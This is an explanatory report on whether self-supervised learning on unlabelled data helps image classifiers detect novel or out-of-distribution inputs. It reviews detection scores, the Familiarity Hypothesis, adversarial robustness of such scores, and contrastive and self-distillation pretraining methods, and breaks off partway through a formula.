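# Can self-supervised learning on unlabelled data help a model recognise novel inputs?

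## What counts as a novel input, and why might unlabelled data help?

A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Developers usually train it on hand-labelled examples, but users may then give it inputs unlike any of those examples. The model still assigns them a label from its list, often with high confidence. One proposed remedy is self-supervised learning, which trains a model on unlabelled data by having it predict, for instance, a hidden part of an image from the rest. Unlabelled data are cheap to collect and far more varied than labelled data. Researchers hope that a model first trained on them will handle unfamiliar inputs better, or at least give some sign when its answer is unreliable.

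One example is the auto-rickshaw, or tuk-tuk, a three-wheeled taxi common in Indian cities. Cityscapes, a standard collection of labelled European street images, has no label for it. *Handling new target classes in semantic segmentation with domain adaptation* (Bucher, Vu and colleagues, 2020) shows the output of a street-scene model that also lacked this label. The model had to give every pixel one of its known labels, so it could not label tuk-tuks correctly and marked two of them as a patchwork of car and truck.

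### Novel classes and covariate shift

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the data that define the task, usually the labelled training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different source. The tuk-tuk is OOD because it belongs to a novel class, one that has no label in the labelled set, so every answer available to the model is wrong. Researchers also call this semantic shift. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when a car is seen at night.

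*ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which introduces a test set built to isolate novel classes, distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. Covariate shift changes P(x), the distribution of the inputs, but not P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Under semantic shift, the labels of the new inputs do not overlap with the training labels.

Images of Indian roads contain both new kinds of object and familiar kinds that look different. In *IDD*, Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) labelled 10,004 images from drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad, and needed labels that Cityscapes lacks, including auto-rickshaw, animal and billboard. They also tested models on 16 labels that the datasets share, using mean intersection over union. This is the area where the predicted and true regions for a label overlap, divided by the area that either one covers, then averaged over the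 labels. A model trained on Cityscapes scored 76% on Cityscapes and 34% on the Indian images. Its score for buses fell from 78% to 19%, and for traffic lights from 67% to 8%. Harder images explain only a little of this, since the same kind of network trained on the Indian images reached 70% on them. The drop is not purely due to covariate shift, because the mix of objects also differs, with far more motorcycles in the Indian images, but the model had been trained on every label in the comparison.

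Newer detectors still show this gap. Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2026) collected images from 3,679 traffic cameras in Bengaluru for *BMD-45* and used them to test models trained on UA-DETRAC, a set of Chinese highway footage with four vehicle labels. These models scored 33.6% on mean average precision, which measures how well the predicted boxes match the real vehicles in position and label. Models trained on the Bengaluru images scored 83.8%, and a large difference remained after the researchers accounted for vehicle types missing from UA-DETRAC.

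Whether an input counts as a novel class depends on the label list as well as on the input. Dietterich's *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision* gives the example of a chihuahua shown to a classifier trained only on beagles and golden retrievers. If the label is "dog", the chihuahua is an unusual member of a known class, and "dog" is the right answer. If the labels are breeds, the chihuahua belongs to a novel class, and none of the labels is right.

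Papers disagree on what counts as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID, because the classifier should handle them, and only novel classes as OOD. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats both as shifts worth detecting. For example, a driving system needs one detector to flag a bicycle as an unknown category and another to flag that night has fallen and its accuracy may drop. This report uses OOD for both and specifies which one is meant. The distinction matters in practice because detectors can respond to the wrong kind of shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods for detecting novel classes relied heavily on covariate shift, so they could flag a familiar class in an unfamiliar style.

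Novel inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the in-distribution data. Near-OOD inputs resemble it closely, while far-OOD inputs plainly do not. For a model trained on some dog breeds, an unseen breed is near-OOD and a lorry is far-OOD. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) traces the distinction to work from 2020 and 2021, and explains that near-OOD is the harder test because the new images usually share both style and subject matter with the in-distribution images. A high score on far-OOD data may therefore reflect little more than a difference in image style.

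### A right answer or a warning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, lists handling novel inputs as one of five research problems about accidents in AI systems. The researchers had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings perform badly on noisy ones while reporting high confidence. They also described more serious hypothetical failures, such as a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap, or a classifier that reports such high confidence in a wrong diagnosis that no doctor reviews the case. The paper considers a model trained on one distribution, p₀, and deployed on another, p\*, for which developers have few labels or none. The researchers wanted the model to often perform well on p\*, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

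People often call both abilities "robustness", but a model can have one without the other. If an input belongs to a class outside the model's fixed label list, the model can't label it correctly and can at best give a warning. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a standard survey, therefore holds that the model should make no prediction. This is called abstention, and it can mean declining to answer or passing the case to a person or a fallback system. Under covariate shift, a right answer does exist, so abstention is less useful. For example, a self-driving car that hands over control whenever it rains still leaves most of the problem of driving in rain unsolved.

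Warning that a prediction may be wrong can also be easier than making a correct one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that even when new data looks too different for accurate predictions, it may still be possible to estimate that the error rate will be high. Labelling a novel class correctly takes extra information. Bucher and colleagues eventually got a model to label tuk-tuks correctly, but they had to supply the names of the new classes in advance.

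Dietterich, who calls this the "open category problem", concentrates on warning that an object is novel. In an interview with Creighton (2018), *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, he blamed discriminative training, the usual method of teaching a model to tell the classes on its list apart. This method in effect assumes that the world contains only, say, a thousand kinds of object, so the model assigns an object of any other kind to one of the thousand. He proposed computing an anomaly score for each object and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm would trigger a safety action chosen beforehand, such as slowing down and pulling off the road. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, which he wrote with Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), shows how to set that threshold from unlabelled data.

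### What the scores measure

A novelty score is a number computed for each input, and it should be higher the less the input resembles the in-distribution data. Two summary figures for these scores are common in the literature.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input. Suppose two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six OOD-ID pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

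FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. This definition treats ID as the "positive" class, as *ImageNet-OOD* does. Some papers use the same name for the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. The two numbers can differ a lot for the same detector. FPR@95 below always has the first meaning.

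Neither figure depends on how common novel inputs are, although that rate matters a great deal to a user of the system. Suppose 1 input in 100 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel inputs while flagging 20% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 novel ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so under 5% of its alarms are correct. The table shows the same detector at three rates of novelty.

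| Novel inputs | Novel inputs flagged, of 10,000 inputs | Ordinary inputs flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 1,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 1,800 | 35% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 1,980 | 4.6% |

For half the alarms in the last row to be right, the detector would have to flag under 1% of ordinary inputs while catching 95% of the novel ones. The threshold used for FPR@95 flags 5% of ordinary inputs by construction, or 495 of the 9,900, so even a detector with a perfect FPR@95 of zero would raise 495 false alarms for 100 true ones. Dietterich notes that anomaly detectors have a significant false-alarm rate in most applications, and that a person then has to examine each alarm.

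In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes an early project with error rates in this range, a system for judging the health of streams from the insects in them. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa, and the classifier reached about 90% accuracy on those. But there are roughly 76,000 species of freshwater insect worldwide, 1,200 of them in the United States, and field samples also contain leaves and trash. In 2011 he estimated the equal error rate for detecting novel classes at 20%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector missed a fifth of the novel specimens and flagged a fifth of the known ones. He judged the classifier unusable until someone solved the novel-class problem. Stream samples are also a fairly favourable setting, since novel specimens are probably much more common there than 1 in 100.

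### The proposal

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation or features. Self-supervised pretraining trains the encoder on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself, before any task-specific training. Developers can then train a classifier on top of the encoder with whatever labels they have, and compute a novelty score from the same features.

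It makes sense to start with the encoder because, as Dietterich argues, no method can detect a novel input if the encoder gives it nearly the same features as a familiar one. Training on labels alone makes this likely, since the encoder needs only the features that separate the known classes. A network can tell cars from trucks by size and outline, so it may not retain the features that distinguish a three-wheeler.

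More labels would help, but nobody is going to label 76,000 species of insect, let alone every object that might turn up on a road. Unlabelled images don't have this limit, so Dietterich recommended in his 2024 talk that we "train on all the data we can find", along with altered copies and synthetic images. His example is the Onewheel, an electric board that balances on a single wheel. It would still be novel to a car's vision system, but an encoder trained on enough varied data should have the features to represent it, and so to separate it from every known object.

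*SSD* (2021), a method for finding outliers without labels, rests on a similar argument. If unsupervised training captures the meaning of the in-distribution data, an input that lacks that meaning should be far from that data in the feature space. But *SSD* trains only on unlabelled examples from the in-distribution source, while Dietterich would train on everything. If that included pictures of tuk-tuks, the encoder would have been trained on them even though the classifier had no label for them. Even very broad training leaves some things out, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of models pretrained at the largest scale, describes them as still limited by their training data.

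So far this argument only covers what features could register, and whether they do depends on how the training uses the unlabelled data. The model that marked tuk-tuks as part car and part truck had trained on unlabelled images from the new setting, though by a different method from self-supervised pretraining. That method drew the features of the old and new images together, and Bucher and colleagues warn that doing this naively can make the features of new objects more like those of known ones.

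The argument also supports detecting novel inputs more directly than it supports classifying them correctly. A novelty score only requires unfamiliar inputs to have features that differ from those of familiar ones. For a model to stay accurate under covariate shift, an image of a car at dusk, for example, must have features similar to those of other cars, and the classifier, trained only on the labelled set, must still label it correctly.

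Unlabelled inputs from deployment can show that P(x) has changed, but confirming that P(y|x) has stayed the same requires labels. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes how relying on this untestable assumption can lead to silent failure.

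## Why do classifiers trained on labels miss what is new?

A classifier can miss a novel object because its encoder gives the object nearly the same features as a known class. It can also miss one whose features differ, if the novelty score doesn't reflect the difference. The simplest scores are computed directly from the classifier's output and are hard to outperform, so most research on this question starts with them.

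### Two scores from the classifier's output

The final layer of a classifier holds one list of weights for each known class. It multiplies each feature of the image by the class's weight for that feature and adds up the results. The total is the class's logit:

ℓₖ = wₖ₁z₁ + wₖ₂z₂ + … + wₖₙzₙ

Here z₁ to zₙ are the features and wₖ₁ to wₖₙ are the weights for class k. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

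pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + …)

The model answers with the most probable class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the probability of that class, called the maximum softmax probability, to detect novel inputs. The lower it is, the more likely the input is to be novel.

They knew that the probability is misleading if read literally. Exponentials grow fast, so a small lead in the logits becomes near-certainty, and their classifier of handwritten digits labelled random noise with an average confidence of 91%. But real digits usually got even higher confidence, so ranking inputs by confidence was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.90. The score did worse on inputs closer to the training data. With a model trained to tag parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, it separated newspaper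 text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, and from blog posts with only 0.61.

Softmax causes another problem when many classes look alike. Suppose a classifier knows huskies, malamutes and lorries, and a clear photo of a dog gets logits of 10, 10 and 1. Softmax splits the probability evenly between the two breeds, so the maximum is only 50% and the photo looks novel. A second image with logits of 4, −3 and −4 gets 99.9% for husky, although its features match a husky far less well. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore used the largest logit itself as the score, which rates the dog photo as the more familiar of the two. With ten classes this made almost no difference (an average AUROC of 0.902 against 0.901). With 365 types of scene it raised the average from 0.76 to 0.86.

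More accurate classifiers are also better at detecting novel inputs. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) measured a correlation of 0.95 on small benchmarks between a model's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting novel ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the correlation across different kinds of network was weaker, at 0.88 for novel classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that didn't. When they trained an ordinary classifier for longer and on more varied images, its maximum logit detected novel classes better than the best specialised methods on four of six benchmarks. This is a little puzzling, since a logit only measures how well an image fits a known class.

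### The Familiarity Hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that these scores work mainly by detecting that familiar features are absent, and hardly at all by detecting that novel features are present. A photo of a dog activates features for things such as fur and muzzles, which have positive weights for "dog", so the "dog" logit is high. An electric unicycle activates few of the features that any known class relies on, so all the logits are low. The network can therefore flag the unicycle without any feature that represents it.

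Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested it on all ten. Images of known classes activated about 10 features above a threshold of 1, while images of novel classes activated only about 6. This pattern may not hold for every network. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) cite conflicting reports on whether novel images produce smaller or larger features overall, and conclude that there is no consistent rule.

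A second experiment tested whether the missing features belong to the object or to its background. Dietterich and Guyer used photographs in which annotators had outlined each object, with eight kinds of object as known classes and seven as novel ones. They heavily blurred the object and left the background sharp. If a feature's activity changed, it had to depend at least partly on the object. They then compared each feature's contribution to the winning logit in a novel image with its usual contribution for that class. In the image with the highest novelty score, features tied to the object lowered the logit by about 7.5. Features that normally respond to the object and count in the class's favour accounted for 6.2 of this decrease, and features that normally become active when the object is missing and count against the class accounted for 1.1. Other features tied to the object accounted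 for the remaining 0.2 or so.

The first of these groups explained nearly all the variation in novelty scores across the 857 novel images. The novel images that the network missed, those with the lowest novelty scores, activated these features more than usual, so the network treated each object as a strong example of a known class.

If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a known object should make it look novel. The maximum logit separated sharp images of known and novel objects with an AUROC of 0.671. When the researchers blurred the known objects and left the novel ones sharp, the AUROC fell to 0.540, close to chance. I would not put too much weight on this test, because a badly blurred bicycle is itself unusual, and a detector that responded to unusual images might flag it too. The breakdown by feature is stronger evidence.

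### What extra classes changed

If the hypothesis is right, training on more classes should also help, because it would make the features for the known classes more specific. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They picked 10 as known and 10 as novel, and either left out the other 80 or added them to the training set with their labels. In both cases, the novelty score used only the logits of the 10 known classes. Adding the 80 classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

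Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones after this training. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes, reached only 0.588, against 0.540 without the extra classes. That gain is within the variation between random choices of classes. So the 80 classes made the known classes easier to recognise, but there is little sign that they gave novel objects distinctive features. Dietterich and Guyer mention a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines were afterwards almost blind to lines in the other direction. They suggest that networks may likewise detect only the kinds of variation that were present in training.

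This result is encouraging for training on broader data, but it is far from showing that unlabelled data would have the same effect. The 80 extra classes had labels and came from the same collection as the novel ones, so they were probably much closer to the novel objects than random images would be. Dietterich's later argument for training on all available data also depends on features that represent the novel object itself, whereas here detection improved because novel objects triggered fewer false matches.

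The Mahalanobis result may not generalise either. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained document model with one type of document left out, and the Mahalanobis score detected the missing type with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. Dietterich and Guyer's networks were not pretrained, but the data and the type of network also differed, so the comparison can't show that pretraining was the reason for the different result.

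### When familiarity misleads

A score that measures familiarity will fail on an image that contains both a familiar object and a novel one, because the familiar object produces a high logit and the novel one goes unnoticed. This is normal on a road, where a novel object such as a tuk-tuk usually appears among familiar cars. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately, but this works only if the system can locate objects it has no label for.

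They also predicted that an attacker could easily hide a novel object, since it is enough to raise the logit of any one known class. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on a network with 20 known and 180 novel classes. Their attacks use the network's own weights to work out how changing each pixel would affect the logits. The simplest version takes a single step:

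x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image, L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the largest logit, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of L, which gives the direction to change each pixel. The number ε limits the size of the change. To make a familiar image look novel, the attacker subtracts the step instead.

Without an attack, the maximum-logit score had an AUROC of 0.83. When the attacker knew which images were novel and made only those look familiar, a one-step attack reduced the AUROC to 0.12, and an attack with many small steps reduced it to 0.01, which almost perfectly reverses the ranking. Making familiar images look novel was somewhat harder, with an AUROC of 0.34 after one step and 0.06 after many.

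An attacker who doesn't know which images are novel has to alter all of them. Raising the logits then left the ranking largely intact, because familiar images also moved up. Lowering them destroyed the ranking. But AUROC measures only the ranking, so it understates the danger of raising the logits. A deployed system compares each score with a fixed threshold, and the attack could push the median maximum logit above the 99th percentile of the original images. Most of the altered images would therefore pass as familiar.

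These results come from one dataset and one small network, and the attacker had full access to the network's weights. They matter most where somebody wants to fool the system. Ordinary novel inputs, such as a tuk-tuk, usually don't involve anyone trying to do that, and for them the amount of information in the features matters more.

### Missing features and ignored ones

An encoder may still register something unusual in an input with low familiarity. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that the final layer often discards this information. For each class, that layer gives many features a weight near zero, because those features matter only for other classes. A novel object may activate them strongly, but the small weights remove most of the effect.

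The COSTARR paper gives an example using novel images that a network had confidently assigned to a single ImageNet class. Their average logit was 8.1, compared with 9.0 for real members of the class, so the logit hardly separated the two groups. The paper's own score, also called COSTARR, compares an image's features with the class average both before and after the weighting, then multiplies the result by a rescaled logit. This score was 0.37 for the novel images and 0.65 for the real members.

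COSTARR beat the maximum logit on all five networks tested, but the evidence for its explanation, that the weights discard useful information, varies between networks. With ResNet-50, an older network, a version using only the weighted features scored 0.37 on a combined measure of classification and rejection, while one using only the unweighted features scored 0.68, which fits that explanation. With the much newer Hiera-H, the two versions scored 0.807 and 0.809, so there was almost no lost information to recover.

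*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues, more radically, that using a classifier trained only on known classes to find novel inputs is a mistake that better scores won't fix. A distance score measures how unusual an input's features are, and a logit score measures how unsure the model is about which known label to choose. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different source.

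Their clearest example is a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The researchers then showed it dogs. A network only has to detect an animal to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, and the features it computed for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

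To measure this problem in larger models, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of known images from those of novel ones. A real detector could not be trained this way because the novel images are not available in advance. They then tested the oracle on further images from the same sources. If it still makes mistakes, they conclude that the features themselves are indistinguishable, and they call 1 minus its AUROC the irreducible error. However, these mistakes only show that a linear classifier could not fully separate the features. A more flexible classifier might do better, so the true irreducible error could be somewhat lower.

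A second test checks for irrelevant features. An encoder may well represent the difference between known and novel images along only a few of its many dimensions, but a distance score adds up differences along all of them. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the known and novel features together. They kept between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the best Mahalanobis result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet models. For the two transformers among them, it accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

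Developers could not use this method, because it requires examples of the novel inputs, and the best directions vary with the type of novel input. Directions chosen to detect *ImageNet-OOD*'s novel classes made the score worse at detecting textures and images from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

Balachandran found a similar gap in documents and text. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained with examples of the novel class could distinguish it from the known classes with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and detectors trained without such examples did not match this. The hardest case was a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, where those detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the classifier reached 0.88.

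But Balachandran also shows that some dramatic failures come from errors in the test. One detector scored 0.326 on memos, well below chance, because memos were labelled as novel even though the training data included that class. After he removed memos from training, the same method scored 0.911.

Li and colleagues criticise logit scores mainly because a model can be uncertain about an image that isn't novel. Many ImageNet photos show objects from several of the dataset's classes, so the model should be uncertain which label applies. Logit scores separated these ordinary photos from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Models were also often very confident about images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. Across 14 models and three sets of novel images, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, meaning that about two thirds of the novel images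 were classed as known.

Their example from language is less persuasive. A model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from image captions, which is no better than guessing. But these pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so this is covariate shift. Accepting them does no harm if the model still classifies them correctly.

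I think Li and colleagues are right that these scores measure something other than novelty, but the scores can still be useful. Dietterich and Guyer's 0.886 came from the kind of classifier that Li and colleagues criticise. Part of the gap below the oracle also arises because no detector can know in advance what will turn up.

### Larger models, pretraining and outlier exposure

Li and colleagues write that extensive pretraining over many classes "can be a useful intervention" and generally improves detection, since models that train on more varied data learn more features. But they argue that it does not remove the underlying problem. The largest model they tested was a version of DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained without labels on 142 million images. On the novel classes of *ImageNet-OOD*, it still had an irreducible error of over 5%, and the best available score remained well below the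 oracle.

The improvement was still large. With the maximum logit, the FPR@95 on those classes was 80% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels and 45% for the DINOv2 model. The models also differ greatly in size, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to pretraining. A system that accepts 45% of novel objects is not safe to rely on alone, but an oracle error of 5 or 6% suggests that the features already contain the necessary information and that most of the remaining failures come from the score.

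The researchers also tested outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images to the training set and trains the model to classify them with as little confidence as possible. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most novel classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. But it reduced accuracy by over 10% under covariate shift, where images of known classes were corrupted or came from other collections. Training a model to have low confidence on unfamiliar images also lowers its confidence on familiar objects in unfamiliar settings.

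Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to porcupines. Ensembles, which train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, also fall short, because the models disagree less as they train on more in-distribution data, even though novel objects don't become any less common.

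### Does the argument reach encoders trained without labels?

The network in the dog example ignored the difference between cats and dogs because its three labels didn't require it. An encoder that learns by predicting hidden parts of images won't necessarily fail in this way, since it may need to represent a dog's muzzle in order to fill it in. But it will still have the problem of irrelevant features, which could even get worse, because a richer encoder has more features that don't matter for any given novel object.

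A model trained without labels to estimate how probable each input is can also fail, as Li and colleagues show with a simple case. Suppose known inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and novel ones come from an identical curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the known inputs treats values far from 0 in either direction as unusual, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, treats larger numbers as more unusual and gets 0.92, the best possible result. The wrong model does better because the novel inputs happen to be larger, which the developer could not have learned from the known data.

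In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove that training without labels can also leave out the features needed to detect new labels. Suppose each image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the training task can be solved from x₁ alone. The most compressed representation z that still solves the task then contains no information about x₂ (I(x₂; z) = 0). If the labels depend on x₂, no score based on z can detect a new label, a failure Yang and colleagues call label blindness.

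One common self-supervised task is to recognise that two altered images come from the same photo. With photos of faces, a network can do this from the person's hair and face shape without representing their expression. When the researchers held out some expressions as novel classes, detectors based on this kind of training scored close to chance, while the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier scored about 0.71. The pattern was similar for models of car.

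The theorem assumes complete independence and perfect compression, which real encoders only approximate. The experiments trained these self-supervised encoders only on the known classes, as *SSD* did, not on broad data. They show that dropping the labels is not enough, but they don't test Dietterich's proposal to train on everything.

Even an encoder trained on very broad data loses whatever its training task teaches it to ignore. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that DINOv2 detected novel classes better than the other encoders compared, but could barely detect corrupted images, because its training explicitly makes its features insensitive to corruption. This insensitivity makes a blurred or noisy photo hard to flag, but it should also help a classifier built on those features label the photo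 correctly.

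## What do models learn from unlabelled data that labels would not teach them?

Training preserves a feature only if it helps to lower the loss, the measure of a model's errors on its training task. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may therefore lose the features needed to recognise a three-wheeler. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals point out in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) that a label chosen from 1,024 categories carries only 10 bits of information, while an image may contain thousands. They add that features from image classifiers tend to lack information about colour and the number of objects, and that features suited to transcribing speech may be poor at identifying the speaker.

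Self-supervised tasks change which features lower the loss. Van den Oord and his co-authors trained a network to pick out the true continuation of a speech recording from several candidates, without transcripts or speaker names. A linear classifier on the resulting features identified the speaker, out of 251 people, with 97.4% accuracy, and the speech sound, out of 41, with 64.6% accuracy. Networks trained directly on those labels reached 98.5% and 74.6%. A single set of features therefore held information about both the speaker and the speech sounds, though it was clearly worse than direct training on the speech sounds. Which features a network learns depends on the task, and the main self-supervised tasks differ a lot.

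### Predicting a rotation

*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018) uses one of the simplest tasks. A program turns each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to work out which. The loss for an image x is the average over the four turns:

L(x) = −¼ Σᵣ log p(r | Rᵣ(x))

Here Rᵣ(x) is the image after turn r, and p is the probability the network gives to the correct turn. Guessing gives a loss of log 4, or about 1.39 (all logarithms in these losses are natural).

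Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, use a zebra to illustrate the benefit of training a network to predict which way up an image is. Stripes may be enough to classify the animal, but they look much the same upside down, so the network needs the animal's shape to predict its orientation. This training therefore encourages the network to learn how parts are arranged, such as legs below a body or wheels below a roof.

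Colour and most differences between upright vehicles do little to help a network predict how an image has been rotated. Cars and tuk-tuks both have their wheels at the bottom, so a network could get the rotation right for both without telling them apart. The task is also nearly useless for objects with no usual orientation, such as cells under a microscope.

### Telling individual images apart

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, asked whether a network could learn good features by distinguishing individual images instead of classes. Contrastive learning turns this into a matching task. The best-known version for images is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph in a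 batch, using random crops, colour changes and blur. An encoder turns each copy into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns those features into a shorter list of numbers. For each copy, the model must find the other copy of the same photograph among all the copies in the batch.

The usual loss for this task is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and his co-authors introduced. For one copy with K negatives (copies of other photographs), it is:

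L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the copy and its true partner, and s₁ to s_K are the similarities between the copy and the negatives. Each is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Apart from the temperature, this is the softmax of an ordinary classifier, with the candidate images in place of classes.

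Suppose the image is a tuk-tuk and there are two negatives, a small van and a dog. The tuk-tuk's similarity is 0.8 to its partner, 0.5 to the van and 0.1 to the dog, and τ is 0.5. The exponentials are:

- partner: exp(1.6) = 4.95
- van: exp(1.0) = 2.72
- dog: exp(0.2) = 1.22

The partner's share is 4.95/8.89, or 0.557, so the loss is −log 0.557 = 0.59. Suppose the encoder begins to represent the number of wheels, and the similarity to the van drops to 0.2. The van's exponential falls to 1.49, the partner's share rises to 0.646 and the loss falls to 0.44. This training signal requires no label for tuk-tuks, and training a classifier with only the labels "car" and "truck" would not have encouraged the same change.

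A lower temperature makes the network concentrate on the most similar negatives. In the original example, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the van's share of the total for the two negatives from 69% to 98%. But better matching doesn't always produce better features. When Chen and his co-authors lowered the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05, matching accuracy rose from 87.8% to 90.5%, while the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features fell from 64.4% to 59.7%.

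The task does not guarantee that the network will keep any particular feature, either. The network needs to represent the wheels, for example, only if it can't separate the images more easily in some other way. The largest batch held 8,192 photographs, which gave each copy 16,382 negatives. Fourteen bits are enough to give every candidate its own number, and a few more would make accidental clashes between images rare. That is more than the 10 bits needed to pick one of 1,000 labels, but far less than the image contains.

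SimCLR's results show that training without labels doesn't always preserve fine detail better than training with them. Chen and his co-authors pretrained a large network on ImageNet with and without the labels, then trained linear classifiers on the frozen features for other tasks. The unlabelled version reached 60.0% accuracy on car models and 48.4% on bird species, against 68.8% and 56.4% for the labelled one. When they fine-tuned the whole networks, the unlabelled version did slightly better on both tasks. Either its features already held the details in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use, or the network was a good starting point for learning them.

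### Matching a teacher

Self-distillation does not use explicit negatives. The main examples are Meta's DINO encoders. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation. Training uses two versions of one network, a student and a teacher. The loss directly updates only the student. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so they change more slowly.

From each photograph, a program cuts two large crops and eight small ones. Both networks turn a crop into probabilities over a long list of prototypes, which work like classes without names. DINOv3 has about 256,000 of them. The student has to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to a different crop of the same photograph:

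L = −Σₖ tₖ log sₖ

Here tₖ and sₖ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for prototype k. The two networks could get a perfect loss by assigning every image to the same prototype, which would make the features useless. To prevent this, the method spreads each batch across the prototypes, and another loss term pushes the features of different images apart. Spreading the batch largely serves the same purpose as negatives in contrastive learning.

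Matching crops of the same picture rewards features that the network can infer from part of a scene and that hold for the rest of it. A crop showing only a tuk-tuk's wheel and some of its canvas should lead to the same prototypes as a crop showing the whole vehicle. Anything that appears in only one crop makes the two harder to match, so training encourages the network to ignore small objects at the edge of a picture.

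Siméoni and colleagues found that this problem gets worse with long training. They measured local detail by using the features of small square patches for segmentation, which means labelling each part of an image. Classification of whole images kept improving, but segmentation began to decline after about 200,000 steps. In their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, segmentation ended up worse than it had been early in training. The features of individual patches had become more like the feature of the whole image.

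They repaired much of the damage with a method called Gram anchoring. It compares every pair of patches within an image and keeps the similarities close to those in an earlier version of the network:

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

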